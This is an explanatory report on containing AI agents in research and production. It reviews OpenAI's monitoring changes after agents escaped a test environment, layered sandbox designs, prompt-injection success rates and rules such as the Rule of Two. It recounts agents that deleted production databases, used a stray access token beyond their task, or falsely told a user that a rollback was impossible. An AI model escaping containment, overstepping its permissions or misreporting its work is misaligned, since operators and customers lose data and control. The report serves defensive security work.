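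OpenAI has also extended monitoring to research. Before July, it monitored many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the incident occurred. It now requires monitors that read a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For models as capable as its newer Astra, it requires them for all tool use. Severe alerts page staff under the 30-minute rule described earlier. Additional sensors monitor machines and networks for suspicious activity. OpenAI is also building a way to stop all runs of a given test, agent or type of job at once.

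These changes match the failures in the July timeline well, but OpenAI's August report describes several of them as still under way. The company plans to have its own models attack the environment regularly to check that the boundaries hold. These tests are necessary because research systems change often, and a new service or a hurried exception could reopen the path that the redesign closed.

### Preparing a test before it starts

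Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and resumed them after moving its high-risk sandboxes to stronger isolation. It also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices that it applies internally.

By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. The tester confirms this before every evaluation. The tester also asks the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox. This test might have revealed the weaknesses in OpenAI's package service, but even if the model fails to escape, a longer run or a group of agents might still succeed.

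Testers must also check that each task has a solution. This addresses one of the main causes of the July incident, but it is difficult for a benchmark like ExploitGym because, according to METR, even experts cannot always tell whether a software flaw makes a break-in possible. A laboratory could start with tasks that somebody has solved and keep the rest for a more restricted environment. It could also give the agent an acceptable way to report broken tasks, and OpenAI is now training its models to report them.

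The prompt must state what is in and out of scope as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence may be false, in which case the model may mistake a real website for part of the simulation. Clear instructions can reduce such mistakes, but network controls still have to enforce them. A live monitor given the scope then ends any run that goes outside it.

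### CrowdStrike's seven layers

CrowdStrike covers more of the agent's individual actions than OpenAI's published plan does. It describes seven layers, each of which should still work if another fails:

| CrowdStrike's layer | What it does | Closest measure in OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Network isolation | Blocks outgoing traffic except to listed destinations | Two network layers and no indirect internet access for high-risk work |
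| 2. Virtual machine | Gives each harness its own disposable machine | Virtual machines for high-risk code |
| 3. Containers and system-call filters | Separate the agent's code from the harness inside that machine | None listed |
| 4. Process confinement | Limits the agent to listed files and addresses, and keeps credentials away from it | None listed |
| 5. Tool-call checks | Allow only listed tools and check their arguments | None listed |
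| 6. Command checks | Allow, log or block each command, or ask a person | Monitoring of reasoning and actions |
| 7. Resource limits | Cap time, spending, requests and the number of agents at work | Detection of unusual traffic volumes, and tools to stop runs |

The first four layers apply to everything the agent does, whereas the command and tool checks each cover one kind of action. CrowdStrike expects these checks to miss some actions. An unfamiliar command can get past the command filter, and an agent might act through a channel that neither check covers. In both cases, the network rules and the virtual machine should still limit the effects.

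Resource limits might have helped OpenAI earlier. Agents used the package service so heavily that it broke down on July 4, more than a week after they had gained control of it. CrowdStrike refuses requests above a set limit and flags an agent that keeps reaching it. But a limit for each agent would not have caught 1,200 agents that each made a modest number of requests, so the service would also have needed a limit on total requests.

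Human approval is harder to transfer. CrowdStrike pauses an agent when it tries to install system packages, relax a container's security or raise its own limits, and refuses the request if nobody answers in time. This is practical for a few closely supervised agents. A large laboratory running tens of thousands at once would face severe approval fatigue, so it would have to refuse most such actions automatically or prepare the packages in advance.

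CrowdStrike reports that none of its offensive agents has escaped. This is encouraging, but the company sells security products and does not say how many runs the claim covers or which models it used. It also says that some of its seven layers may be inactive in a given experiment. Researchers should record which layers are on for each run and explain why any are off. A capability test may need to switch off the command checks so the agent can attack its assigned target, but that is no reason to open the network.

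## Containment in production use

Researchers can usually delete the machine and start again after a bad test run, but a company whose agent works on live orders cannot. Its customers bear much of the harm, although they had no say in using an agent. The company can restore a deleted order from a backup, but it cannot take back a disclosed address or a sent email.

An agent in production also needs access for longer than one being tested, whose credentials can expire when the test ends. An agent that issues refunds, for example, needs access every day for months. Task-scoped credentials make a stolen token less dangerous, but the service that issues them must keep giving the agent new ones, so someone has to review regularly whether the agent should still qualify.

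Finally, an outage of the agent itself causes problems once people rely on it. If a monitor pauses the refund agent on a Friday night, customers may wait until Monday for their money. The company could block only refunds, let the agent keep answering questions, and make sure some employees still know how to issue refunds by hand. Without such a fallback, staff will be tempted to loosen the rules for pausing the agent.

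### Agents that damaged live systems

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software from written descriptions, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but it evidently did not restrict the agent's permissions. Replit's chief executive confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data.

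The agent told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but according to his posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the rollback worked. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature that includes database changes, so checking that description would have given him reason to doubt the agent. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. By October, Replit (2025) was also keeping deleted databases for seven days.

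Amazon disputes press accounts of a December 2025 outage that involved its coding agent, Kiro. According to The Decoder, four people told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let Kiro change a customer-facing system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* adds that Kiro had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of human error. Changes normally needed approval from two people.

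Amazon attributes the outage to user error, a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. By its account, the outage affected only Cost Explorer, its tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon now requires peer review for production access. Neither side reports any lost data.

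These accounts differ more about blame than about what happened. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the press reports also describe excessive permissions. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, but the role explains only why the deletion was possible, not why Kiro chose it. The length of the outage is less certain. The 13-hour figure comes from unnamed sources, and Amazon said only that the event was brief, in a reply to Reuters carried by The Standard.

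Amazon also calls the newspaper's claim that a second event affected its cloud business "entirely false". But a repost of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, quotes the company as blaming user error "in both instances" and saying that the second did not affect a customer-facing cloud service. Amazon therefore seems to dispute what the second event affected, not that it happened.

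The best-documented case comes from Alexey Grigorev, who was responsible for it and published a timeline, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, as alexeyondata. In February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. He managed his cloud resources with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes them to match a written description. Claude Code could run Terraform with permission to delete the live systems of his course platform, DataTalks.Club. Claude had advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

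After a mix-up over Terraform's records, the agent deleted the platform's servers, network, automated backups and a database with two and a half years of students' work while cleaning up duplicate resources. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) gives a similar account, which nobody seems to dispute. Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run the commands and for never having fully tested his backups.

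In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at the hosting provider Railway, which took nine seconds. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

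Railway later recovered all the data. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority, but Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed and concedes that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. Crane also wrote that the backups were deleted with the volume, but Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters.

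Crane wrote before the recovery, so his account of the loss is out of date. His complaint about Railway's design is still fair, because customers could not count on a recovery. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told a customer whose volume had disappeared on April 13 that this kind of deletion was permanent. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that customers could now reverse such deletions within 48 hours.

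Crane presents the agent's later list of the rules it had broken as a confession. The agent wrote that list after the event, so it is weaker evidence than the provider's logs. The case still shows that a written rule against destructive actions did not prevent one, even with what Crane calls the industry's flagship model.

Later reports have less evidence behind them. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relays a developer's claim, made in a since-deleted Reddit post, that Claude Code removed 48,218 project files in 103 seconds. The developer had no remote copy. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent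 with access to a production server.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells AI security products. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of deployments.

Some outages blamed on AI do not belong in such a count. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal Amazon documents linked a series of incidents to AI-assisted changes, in connection with outages of the company's shopping site in March 2026. Amazon says that only one outage involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed the tool's inaccurate advice. If that is correct, no agent acted on the live system. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, similarly links some of the November 2026 outages to faulty patches for security flaws that AI had found.

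### The guidance from five countries

On May 1, 2026, as CISA (2026) announced, agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released their joint guidance on agents. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first cybersecurity guidance from these five countries to deal specifically with agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five categories:

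| Risk category | What can go wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker uses its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Components are insecure, permission checks are out of date, or agents are poorly separated | A support agent relies on old approvals after an attacker compromises its scheduling component |
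| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, misleads people or follows an attacker | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace a decision or say who is responsible for it | Several agents process a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide the source of the error |

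One incident can fall into several categories. At PocketOS, the token permitted too much (privilege), nothing separated staging work from production (configuration), and the agent deleted something nobody had asked it to delete (behaviour).

The agencies advise against ever granting agents broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and recommend using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes that have little value.

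The agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until testing methods and standards improve, mainly because it is uncertain how agents will behave. Agents can act in ways their developers did not foresee, and connected agents can turn a small error into a large one. Existing tests only partly reproduce real conditions, and a small change in wording may change their results.

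For deployment, they recommend analysing threats in advance, deciding who owns the risk, and widening the agent's access in phases. An agent that meets an uncertain situation should stop and refer it to a person. If one component fails, the system should keep working in part. High-risk agents should run in separate environments and have no write access to logs. The designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. A person has to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

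An organisation that kept to the limit on tasks and used agents only for low-risk work would seldom need the agencies' rules on credentials for high-impact actions or on deleting critical records. The rules make more sense as protection for organisations that exceed the limit, and the agencies acknowledge that agents already support critical work in infrastructure and defence. After incidents over the summer, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified on September 10, still advises limiting both access and tasks.

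### Anthropic's case for wider access

In May 2026, Anthropic said that Claude routinely had enough access to take down an internal service, which is hard to reconcile with those limits. Anthropic says this access makes its developers more productive.

Its reasoning compares the expected loss with the benefit. If *p* is the chance of a serious failure and *D* the damage it would do, access is worthwhile on average when the benefit *B* satisfies

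*B* > *p* × *D*

Anthropic sees *p* falling and *D* growing. *B* also grows, because agents can now do work that used to need a person or a team, so refusing to deploy them means giving up more. But a more reliable agent can still be a greater risk. If safeguards make failures ten times rarer while wider access makes the worst failure 100 times more damaging, the expected loss rises tenfold. The argument therefore depends on limiting *D*. Anthropic accepts this and says it has put most of its engineering effort into containment.

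The agencies also want to limit the damage, so the disagreement is mainly about how much remaining risk is acceptable. The answer depends partly on who bears the harm. When an internal Anthropic service goes down, the harm falls mainly on the company that chose the risk, and its own engineers can repair the service. The agencies write for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, whose failures hurt people who never agreed to the risk. An average can also mislead a small company, because a single loss could put it out of business before the benefits add up.

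Anthropic could strengthen its case by publishing how many sessions have this level of access, how many outages and near misses they have caused, and how often engineers with the same permissions make comparable mistakes. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but that means little unless somebody has counted the mistakes made with and without them. The agencies' position would be stronger if serious failures continued in deployments with narrow permissions and tested backups, or if many losses turned out to be permanent.

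The cases so far do not resolve the question, because each involved access or recovery controls that both sides would consider inadequate. For the company server, the agencies' limits are the better starting point, because customers would bear much of the harm and restoring a backup would not undo a leak of their addresses.

### Widening access in stages

The agencies' advice to widen access in phases lets a company collect evidence about its own agent before much is at stake. For the engineer's agent, the phases might be these:

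| Stage | What the agent may do | What the company checks before going further |
|---|---|---|
| Copied data | Work on a copy of the system with invented customers | The agent's credentials do not work on the live system |
| Read-only access | Look up live orders through a limited tool | The logs show that it reads only what its tasks require |
| Proposed changes | Draft changes for a person to review and apply | Reviewers find few serious errors, and staff have restored a backup |
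| Limited writes | Make a few kinds of reversible change, up to an hourly limit | The company keeps checking, and moves the agent back a stage after a failure |

An agent can work safely in a copy of the production system only if the copy is fully separate from it. The agents at Replit and PocketOS were working outside production, but both deleted production data. The copy therefore needs its own cloud account and credentials, and the engineer should confirm that the production system rejects those credentials. Anthropic also recommends trying unreviewed outside tools on fake data first.

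Read-only access comes next because, as Anthropic notes, a company can use an agent far more widely if it only reads a database than if it writes to production. The agent can still leak what it reads, and a badly written query can slow the database for customers. Having the agent query a replica, a continuously updated read-only copy of the database, would prevent the slowdown but not the leaks.

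At the third stage, the agent drafts a change and a person applies it. Terraform can first list everything it would create, alter or delete, and Railway's dashboard offers a similar preview. The reviewer has to read that list rather than the agent's summary of it. Grigorev stopped one operation because its list of new resources looked too long, but then let the damaging deletion go ahead because the agent's explanation sounded logical. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

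An agent with limited write access still requires backups that it cannot delete. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform does not manage, and he has switched on deletion protection for the database. Every night, an automated job builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it. This test is worth copying because a backup that nobody has restored may be unusable.

Even a working backup lacks any data added after it was made. If the company backs up its orders at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes them at 11 p.m., restoring the backup leaves 21 hours of orders missing. A delay before permanent deletion avoids that gap if somebody notices in time. But an agent that sets the wrong price on one order in 100 might go unnoticed for longer than Railway's 48 hours or Replit's seven days. The company therefore also needs a record of each change, so that it can reverse the bad changes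 without losing the good orders placed since.

A clean record at one stage is weaker evidence than it may look. Suppose the agent completes *n* independent tasks without a harmful action. At 95% confidence, its failure rate *p* could still be as high as the value that satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

which is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean tasks, the rate could still be 1%, and at 20 tasks a day that would mean a harmful action every five days on average. The calculation also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. A new model, tool or permission breaks that assumption, so the company should test the agent again at an earlier stage.

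### Research and production compared

In all four main cases, the agent used permissions that somebody had given it or left within its reach, and the live system accepted its requests. None of the agents broke out of a sandbox. Grigorev's agent needed cloud access for its work, so a stronger virtual machine would not have prevented the loss, but a role that could not delete databases would have. Production work always requires some access outside the sandbox, so the permissions on that access have to be tight.

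A research agent can often have full control of its own machine, because the machine holds little of value. But over thousands of test runs, an escape becomes likely even if the chance in each run is small, and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident showed that outsiders can then be harmed. The boundary around the machine therefore has to withstand an agent that is trying to get through it. Researchers can usually make this boundary tighter, since most tests do not need live services.

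Containment for production and research agents differs in emphasis. A production agent that runs code beside a sensitive workload still needs strong isolation, and a research agent should not hold credentials that work outside its test.

| | Research use | Production use |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Researchers may switch off those that distort a measurement, but containment stays on | Model safeguards, permission checks and containment all stay on |
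| Permissions | Often broad inside the sandbox, with none outside it | Narrow throughout, with approval for actions that nobody can undo |
| Data | Invented or replaceable | Real, and limited to what the task needs |
| Network | Closed by default, with stored copies or simulated services | Open only to the services and functions that the work needs |
| Reversibility | Staff can delete the machine, but cannot undo effects outside it | Tested backups and rollback reverse many changes, but not leaks or sent messages |
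| Monitoring | Looks mainly for attempts to leave the test, and ends the run | Looks mainly for harmful use of permitted actions, with a fallback for the work if the agent stops |
| Who bears the harm | The laboratory if the boundary holds, outsiders if it fails | Customers and others who rely on the system, even if the boundary holds |

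## Deciding whether an agent may run near sensitive workloads

Under the official advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, the engineer's agent would not run on the company server. A company that uses agents for riskier tasks has to decide where each agent may run and which workloads it may run beside. Seven questions cover most of that decision.

### Seven questions about an agent and its neighbours

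| Question | Answer that rules out sharing | What can offset a milder answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent reach? | Administrator control of a sensitive neighbour | Narrower credentials, fewer tools |
| Does it read untrusted material? | None by itself | Keeping private data away from it, or blocking outgoing messages and changes |
| What do its neighbours hold? | None by itself | Moving the sensitive data, or substituting invented data |
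| What single failure would join them? | Any one flaw or mistake, if nobody could undo the harm | Another boundary that does not depend on the same software or staff |
| Can people undo the harm? | No, if one failure is enough to cause it | Tested backups, delayed deletion |
| How fast would someone notice? | None by itself | Limits on the rate of actions, automatic shutdown |
| How good is the model at attacking systems? | Good enough to break hardened systems alone, if one software boundary protects a sensitive neighbour | Separate hardware, accounts and networks |

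An agent's reach is the first thing to assess because it determines how much the other answers matter. Reach includes more than network addresses and files. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, separates whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. Its example is an agent at a gym whose permissions specified which booking service it could call, but not whose reservations it could change.

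The answers to the fourth and fifth questions are enough to decide most cases. An agent should not share an environment with a neighbouring workload if a single flaw or mistake would connect the two and nobody could undo the resulting harm. Good backups can justify some risk of deleted orders because the orders can be restored, but they don't justify a risk of leaked addresses because backups can't reverse a leak.

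The answers for the company server are all bad. The agent can already reach the customer records and the build system through the engineer's account, without any technical failure. The company could not undo a leak or recall a harmful release from every customer, and it has no independent monitor to alert staff at night.

### Expected loss and repeated attacks

A company can also compare arrangements by their expected loss, *p* × *D*, which comes from Anthropic's argument for wider access. As before, *p* is the probability of a serious failure and *D* is the damage it would do.

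Suppose, using invented figures, that the company puts the chance of a serious failure on its server at 2% a year and the damage at $3 million. The expected loss is $60,000 a year. A safer model that halved the probability would cut this to $30,000. Moving the original model to an environment that costs $20,000 to rebuild would cut it to $400. Reducing the potential damage is usually worthwhile for this reason, and the damage is also easier to estimate. The company can list what the agent can reach, but it has to infer the probability of failure from tests that other people ran with other attacks.

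Those tests often give the success rate of a single attempt, and an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

At 0.1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 9.5%, and 1,000 give 63%, as in the earlier example of agent sessions.

In Anthropic's measurements on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from each failure. This is well below the 9.5% expected from 100 independent attempts with a 0.1% success rate, although learning should have helped the attacker.

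Part of the gap may be rounding. A single-attempt rate of 0.057% would round to 0.1% and would give about 5.5% after 100 independent attempts. Another possible explanation is that attempts on the same target tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose attacks work 1.33% of the time in 7.5% of scenarios and never work in the rest. The average for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but the totals grow very differently:

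| Attempts | All scenarios equally vulnerable | Only 7.5% of scenarios vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5% |

The figures in the right-hand column are reassuring only as averages over many deployments. If a company's agent happened to be in a vulnerable scenario, the chance of a successful attack would be 74% after 100 attempts and close to 100% after 1,000. The engineer can't tell from the published figures whether her agent is in that group. So although the gap is a reason to distrust the formula's precision, it is a poor reason to assume the risk is lower.

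Later models do better. In the August 2026 results described earlier, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% at 95% confidence. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If repeated runs of a scenario mostly go the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent trials, and as many as 4% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable.

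Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that auto mode could stop a malicious software package with plausible set-up instructions. Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. According to Willison, the reviewer failed to stop the agent from running the attacker's code, and in a few runs it then blocked the agent's attempt to shut that code down. A reader pointed out to Willison that this was not classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed hidden instructions. The attack is just as much of a problem for the company. A success rate near zero in a test applies only to the attacks tested, and an attacker can use a different one.

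### When layers fail together

Companies usually respond to such uncertainty by adding layers. If an attack has to get past layers A and B, its chance of success is

*P*(A fails) × *P*(B fails, given that A has failed)

People often replace the second term with B's ordinary failure rate, which is correct only when the layers fail independently. In the earlier calculation for OpenAI's redesign, two independent layers that each failed once in 100 attempts failed together once in 10,000. Suppose instead that the layers are a sandbox and a network proxy on the same host, and that an agent that escapes the sandbox can switch off the proxy half the time. Both layers then fail together once in 200 attempts, 50 times as often.

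When security layers share a weakness, treating them as independent underestimates the risk more with each added layer. CrowdStrike describes its seven layers as independent but gives no failure rates. If each layer independently failed in one of every ten attacks, all seven would fail together in one of every ten million. But if one administrator account could turn off every layer, and an attacker obtained it in one of every 1,000 attacks, all seven would fail together in about one of every 1,000. That is 10,000 times the rate calculated by assuming independence, and an eighth layer under the same account would make almost no difference.

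OpenAI's package service was a shared weakness. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes it as the agents' only permitted route to the network, so even perfect containers would not have kept them offline.

Two layers of isolation can also share a software weakness. When Trail of Bits tested GPT 5.6-Cyber against an ordinary virtual machine, the model first used publicly known flaws in the host's kernel. After the researcher installed every available update, it used flaws whose fixes had not yet reached his version of Linux. After he rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source, it found new flaws. If two virtual machines had run on hosts with the same software, the same attack would probably have worked on both, so the company could not count them as two layers.

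An engineer can look for connections between isolation layers by listing the kernel each layer runs on, the account that administers it and the services it depends on. If two layers share any of these, they could fail together, which is a reason not to multiply their separate failure probabilities to estimate the chance that both fail.

### Three published rules

Several people have tried to reduce the decision to a short rule. The simplest, from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), is to entirely avoid combining private data, untrusted content and external communication. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, since 95% is a failing grade in web security.

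Removing any one element prevents this kind of theft, and external communication is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, for example, restricts outgoing requests without relying on a model to judge them, though hostile text can still affect the answer.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

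- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check, rather than autonomously. The important difference from the trifecta is that [C] covers changes as well as messages. An agent that reads a hostile bug report and can delete the customer database breaks the Rule of Two even if it cannot send anything out.

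One of Meta's example agents closely resembles the engineer's. It writes and runs code across a company's internal systems and can access and change some production systems, so it has [B] and [C]. Meta removes [A] by filtering what the agent reads by author, with human review when the filter blocks something harmless. On the company server, the engineer's agent would not be able to read customer bug reports, web pages or unreviewed packages. It could then run with access to production and still satisfy the rule.

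As that outcome shows, and as Meta acknowledges, the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database had [B] and [C], and by Crane's account no outsider had planted instructions for it. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison also objects to the pairing of [A] and [C], because untrusted input and the power to change things can cause harm even without private data.

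The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy takes a different approach and scores the sandbox. According to georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, it divides a sandbox into seven layers and gives each a strength from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means no control, and 1 means a control that the agent's code can simply ignore. At 2, software outside the code's control enforces the limit, and at 3 the kernel does so irreversibly. A 4 means that the resource is not there to attack. Applied to the company server, before and after a hasty move to a microVM with the same credentials and an open network, the scale gives roughly these scores:

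| Layer | Company server today | MicroVM with the same credentials and network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Resource limits | 0 | 4 |
| 3. Filesystem boundary | 0 | 4 |
| 4. Network boundary | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Credential management | 0 | 1 |
| 6. Action governance | 1 | 1 |
| 7. Observability and audit | 1 | 1 |

Under the taxonomy, data theft counts as addressed only if layers 3, 4 and 5 all score at least 2, so the microVM fails despite its strong isolation. georgebuilds says this combination of a strong virtual machine, an open network and raw credentials is the most common setup and gives a false sense of security. No product scores well on every layer, so the advice is to combine products and take the highest score at each layer.

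Taking the highest score assumes that combining two products opens no new path between them, but a shared service can open one. Nearly every score also came from reading documentation instead of testing the product, according to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments. The article gives OpenAI's network boundary in the Hugging Face incident a 2, which would have met the threshold for the network layer, yet the boundary failed. It also criticises the taxonomy for leaving out what happens after an escape and how quickly an alert reaches a person. The scores do not account for what neighbouring workloads hold, so a sandbox gets the same score beside a customer database as on an empty machine.

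The three approaches agree that the company server is unacceptable today. They disagree about what would fix it:

| Change to the company server | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Taxonomy's data-theft test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Block all outgoing communication, but let the agent change live data | Passes | Fails without supervision | Fails, because files and credentials remain open |
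| Let the agent read only material by trusted authors | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Enforce limits on files, network and credentials, but let the agent read bug reports, look up orders and post to a public bug tracker | Fails | Fails without supervision | Passes |

The last row is the most instructive because every technical limit works as intended, yet an attacker can still obtain a customer's address through a permitted route. The third row has the opposite weakness, since an honest mistake could delete the database. The trifecta and the Rule of Two are quick tests for prompt injection, and the taxonomy helps find missing controls, but the decision still requires estimating how much harm one failure would do.

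### How capable the model is

All three rules apply equally to weak and strong models. This was reasonable while few models could attack a well-defended system without help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, provides strong evidence that some now can. It reports that both OpenAI models compromised AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

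Zero Energy, AISI's hardened cyber range, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitors each machine for attacks. AISI asked the models to take administrator control of the research domain and did not deliberately leave a route to it. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, excluding one run that an unrelated fault interrupted.

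GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had spent five months on the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

The test's conditions limit what the result means for a company, though they do not all point the same way:

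| Condition of the test | What it means for the company server |
|---|---|
| Testers disabled the models' cyber safeguards | A commercial product should be harder to turn to this use |
| The models had an explicit goal to break in | The engineer asks for bug fixes, so her agent would need another reason to attack |
| No security team responded | This resembles the company's server at night |
| A setup error let the models start with access to internal systems, but without login credentials | The engineer's agent also starts inside, and it has credentials |
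| The models had no internet access | An agent online could also look for tools and information |
| The network lacked recent patches and one Windows protection | A better-maintained system might hold longer |

The setup error matters most for this decision. It weakens the result as evidence that a model can break into a company from outside, but an agent in a shared environment starts inside by design. The institute plans to test inside and outside starting positions separately. Speed also matters, because a median run started at 6 p.m. would finish at about 9:30 the next morning, around the time someone would first look at the logs.

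Strong models still fail often in other tests. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attacks on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category. A 39% success rate is not reassuring if the agent can keep trying, and the institute regards its own results as a minimum.

One possible cut-off is the "Critical" cybersecurity rating in OpenAI's safety framework. A model gets this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from only a high-level goal. In preliminary tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. For any model at or near it, a company should assume that a single software boundary will fail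 if the agent has enough time, and should place a second, unrelated boundary behind the first.

Choosing a weaker model delays the risk only briefly. Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says open-weight models lag the leading ones by four to six months, so he expects freely available models to have comparable abilities during 2027. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could already compromise some share of UK company networks unaided. He also advises organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, Help Net Security reports. A supplier may replace an agent's model without any action by the company, so the simplest approach is to plan for the strongest model available.

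### Whether sandboxing can be enough

Better sandboxes may not solve the problem if models can break through strong boundaries. Experts disagree about this, and much of the argument is about what the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident proved.

One group blames the infrastructure. The security expert Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes an open-weight model from 2025 with a suitable harness could have done the same in most networks. He thinks the escape surprised people only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. Coder's chief executive calls the escape a red herring and argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. Green, a cryptographer who presents himself mainly as a referee between the two sides, supports their case with his report that when the package service crashed in July, OpenAI rebuilt it without patching a flaw in its Linux kernel that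 had been public for weeks.

This view is practical because companies know how to patch kernels and close network routes. But it is easier to identify the missing control after an incident than before one. Even the UK institute's specialists, with outside experts reviewing the design, misconfigured a router in a network they had built to resist attack. Green also reports that in September, after OpenAI had begun its redesign, it paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached an outside chatbot through the system that looks up network names. NVIDIA's guidance already covered that kind of gap.

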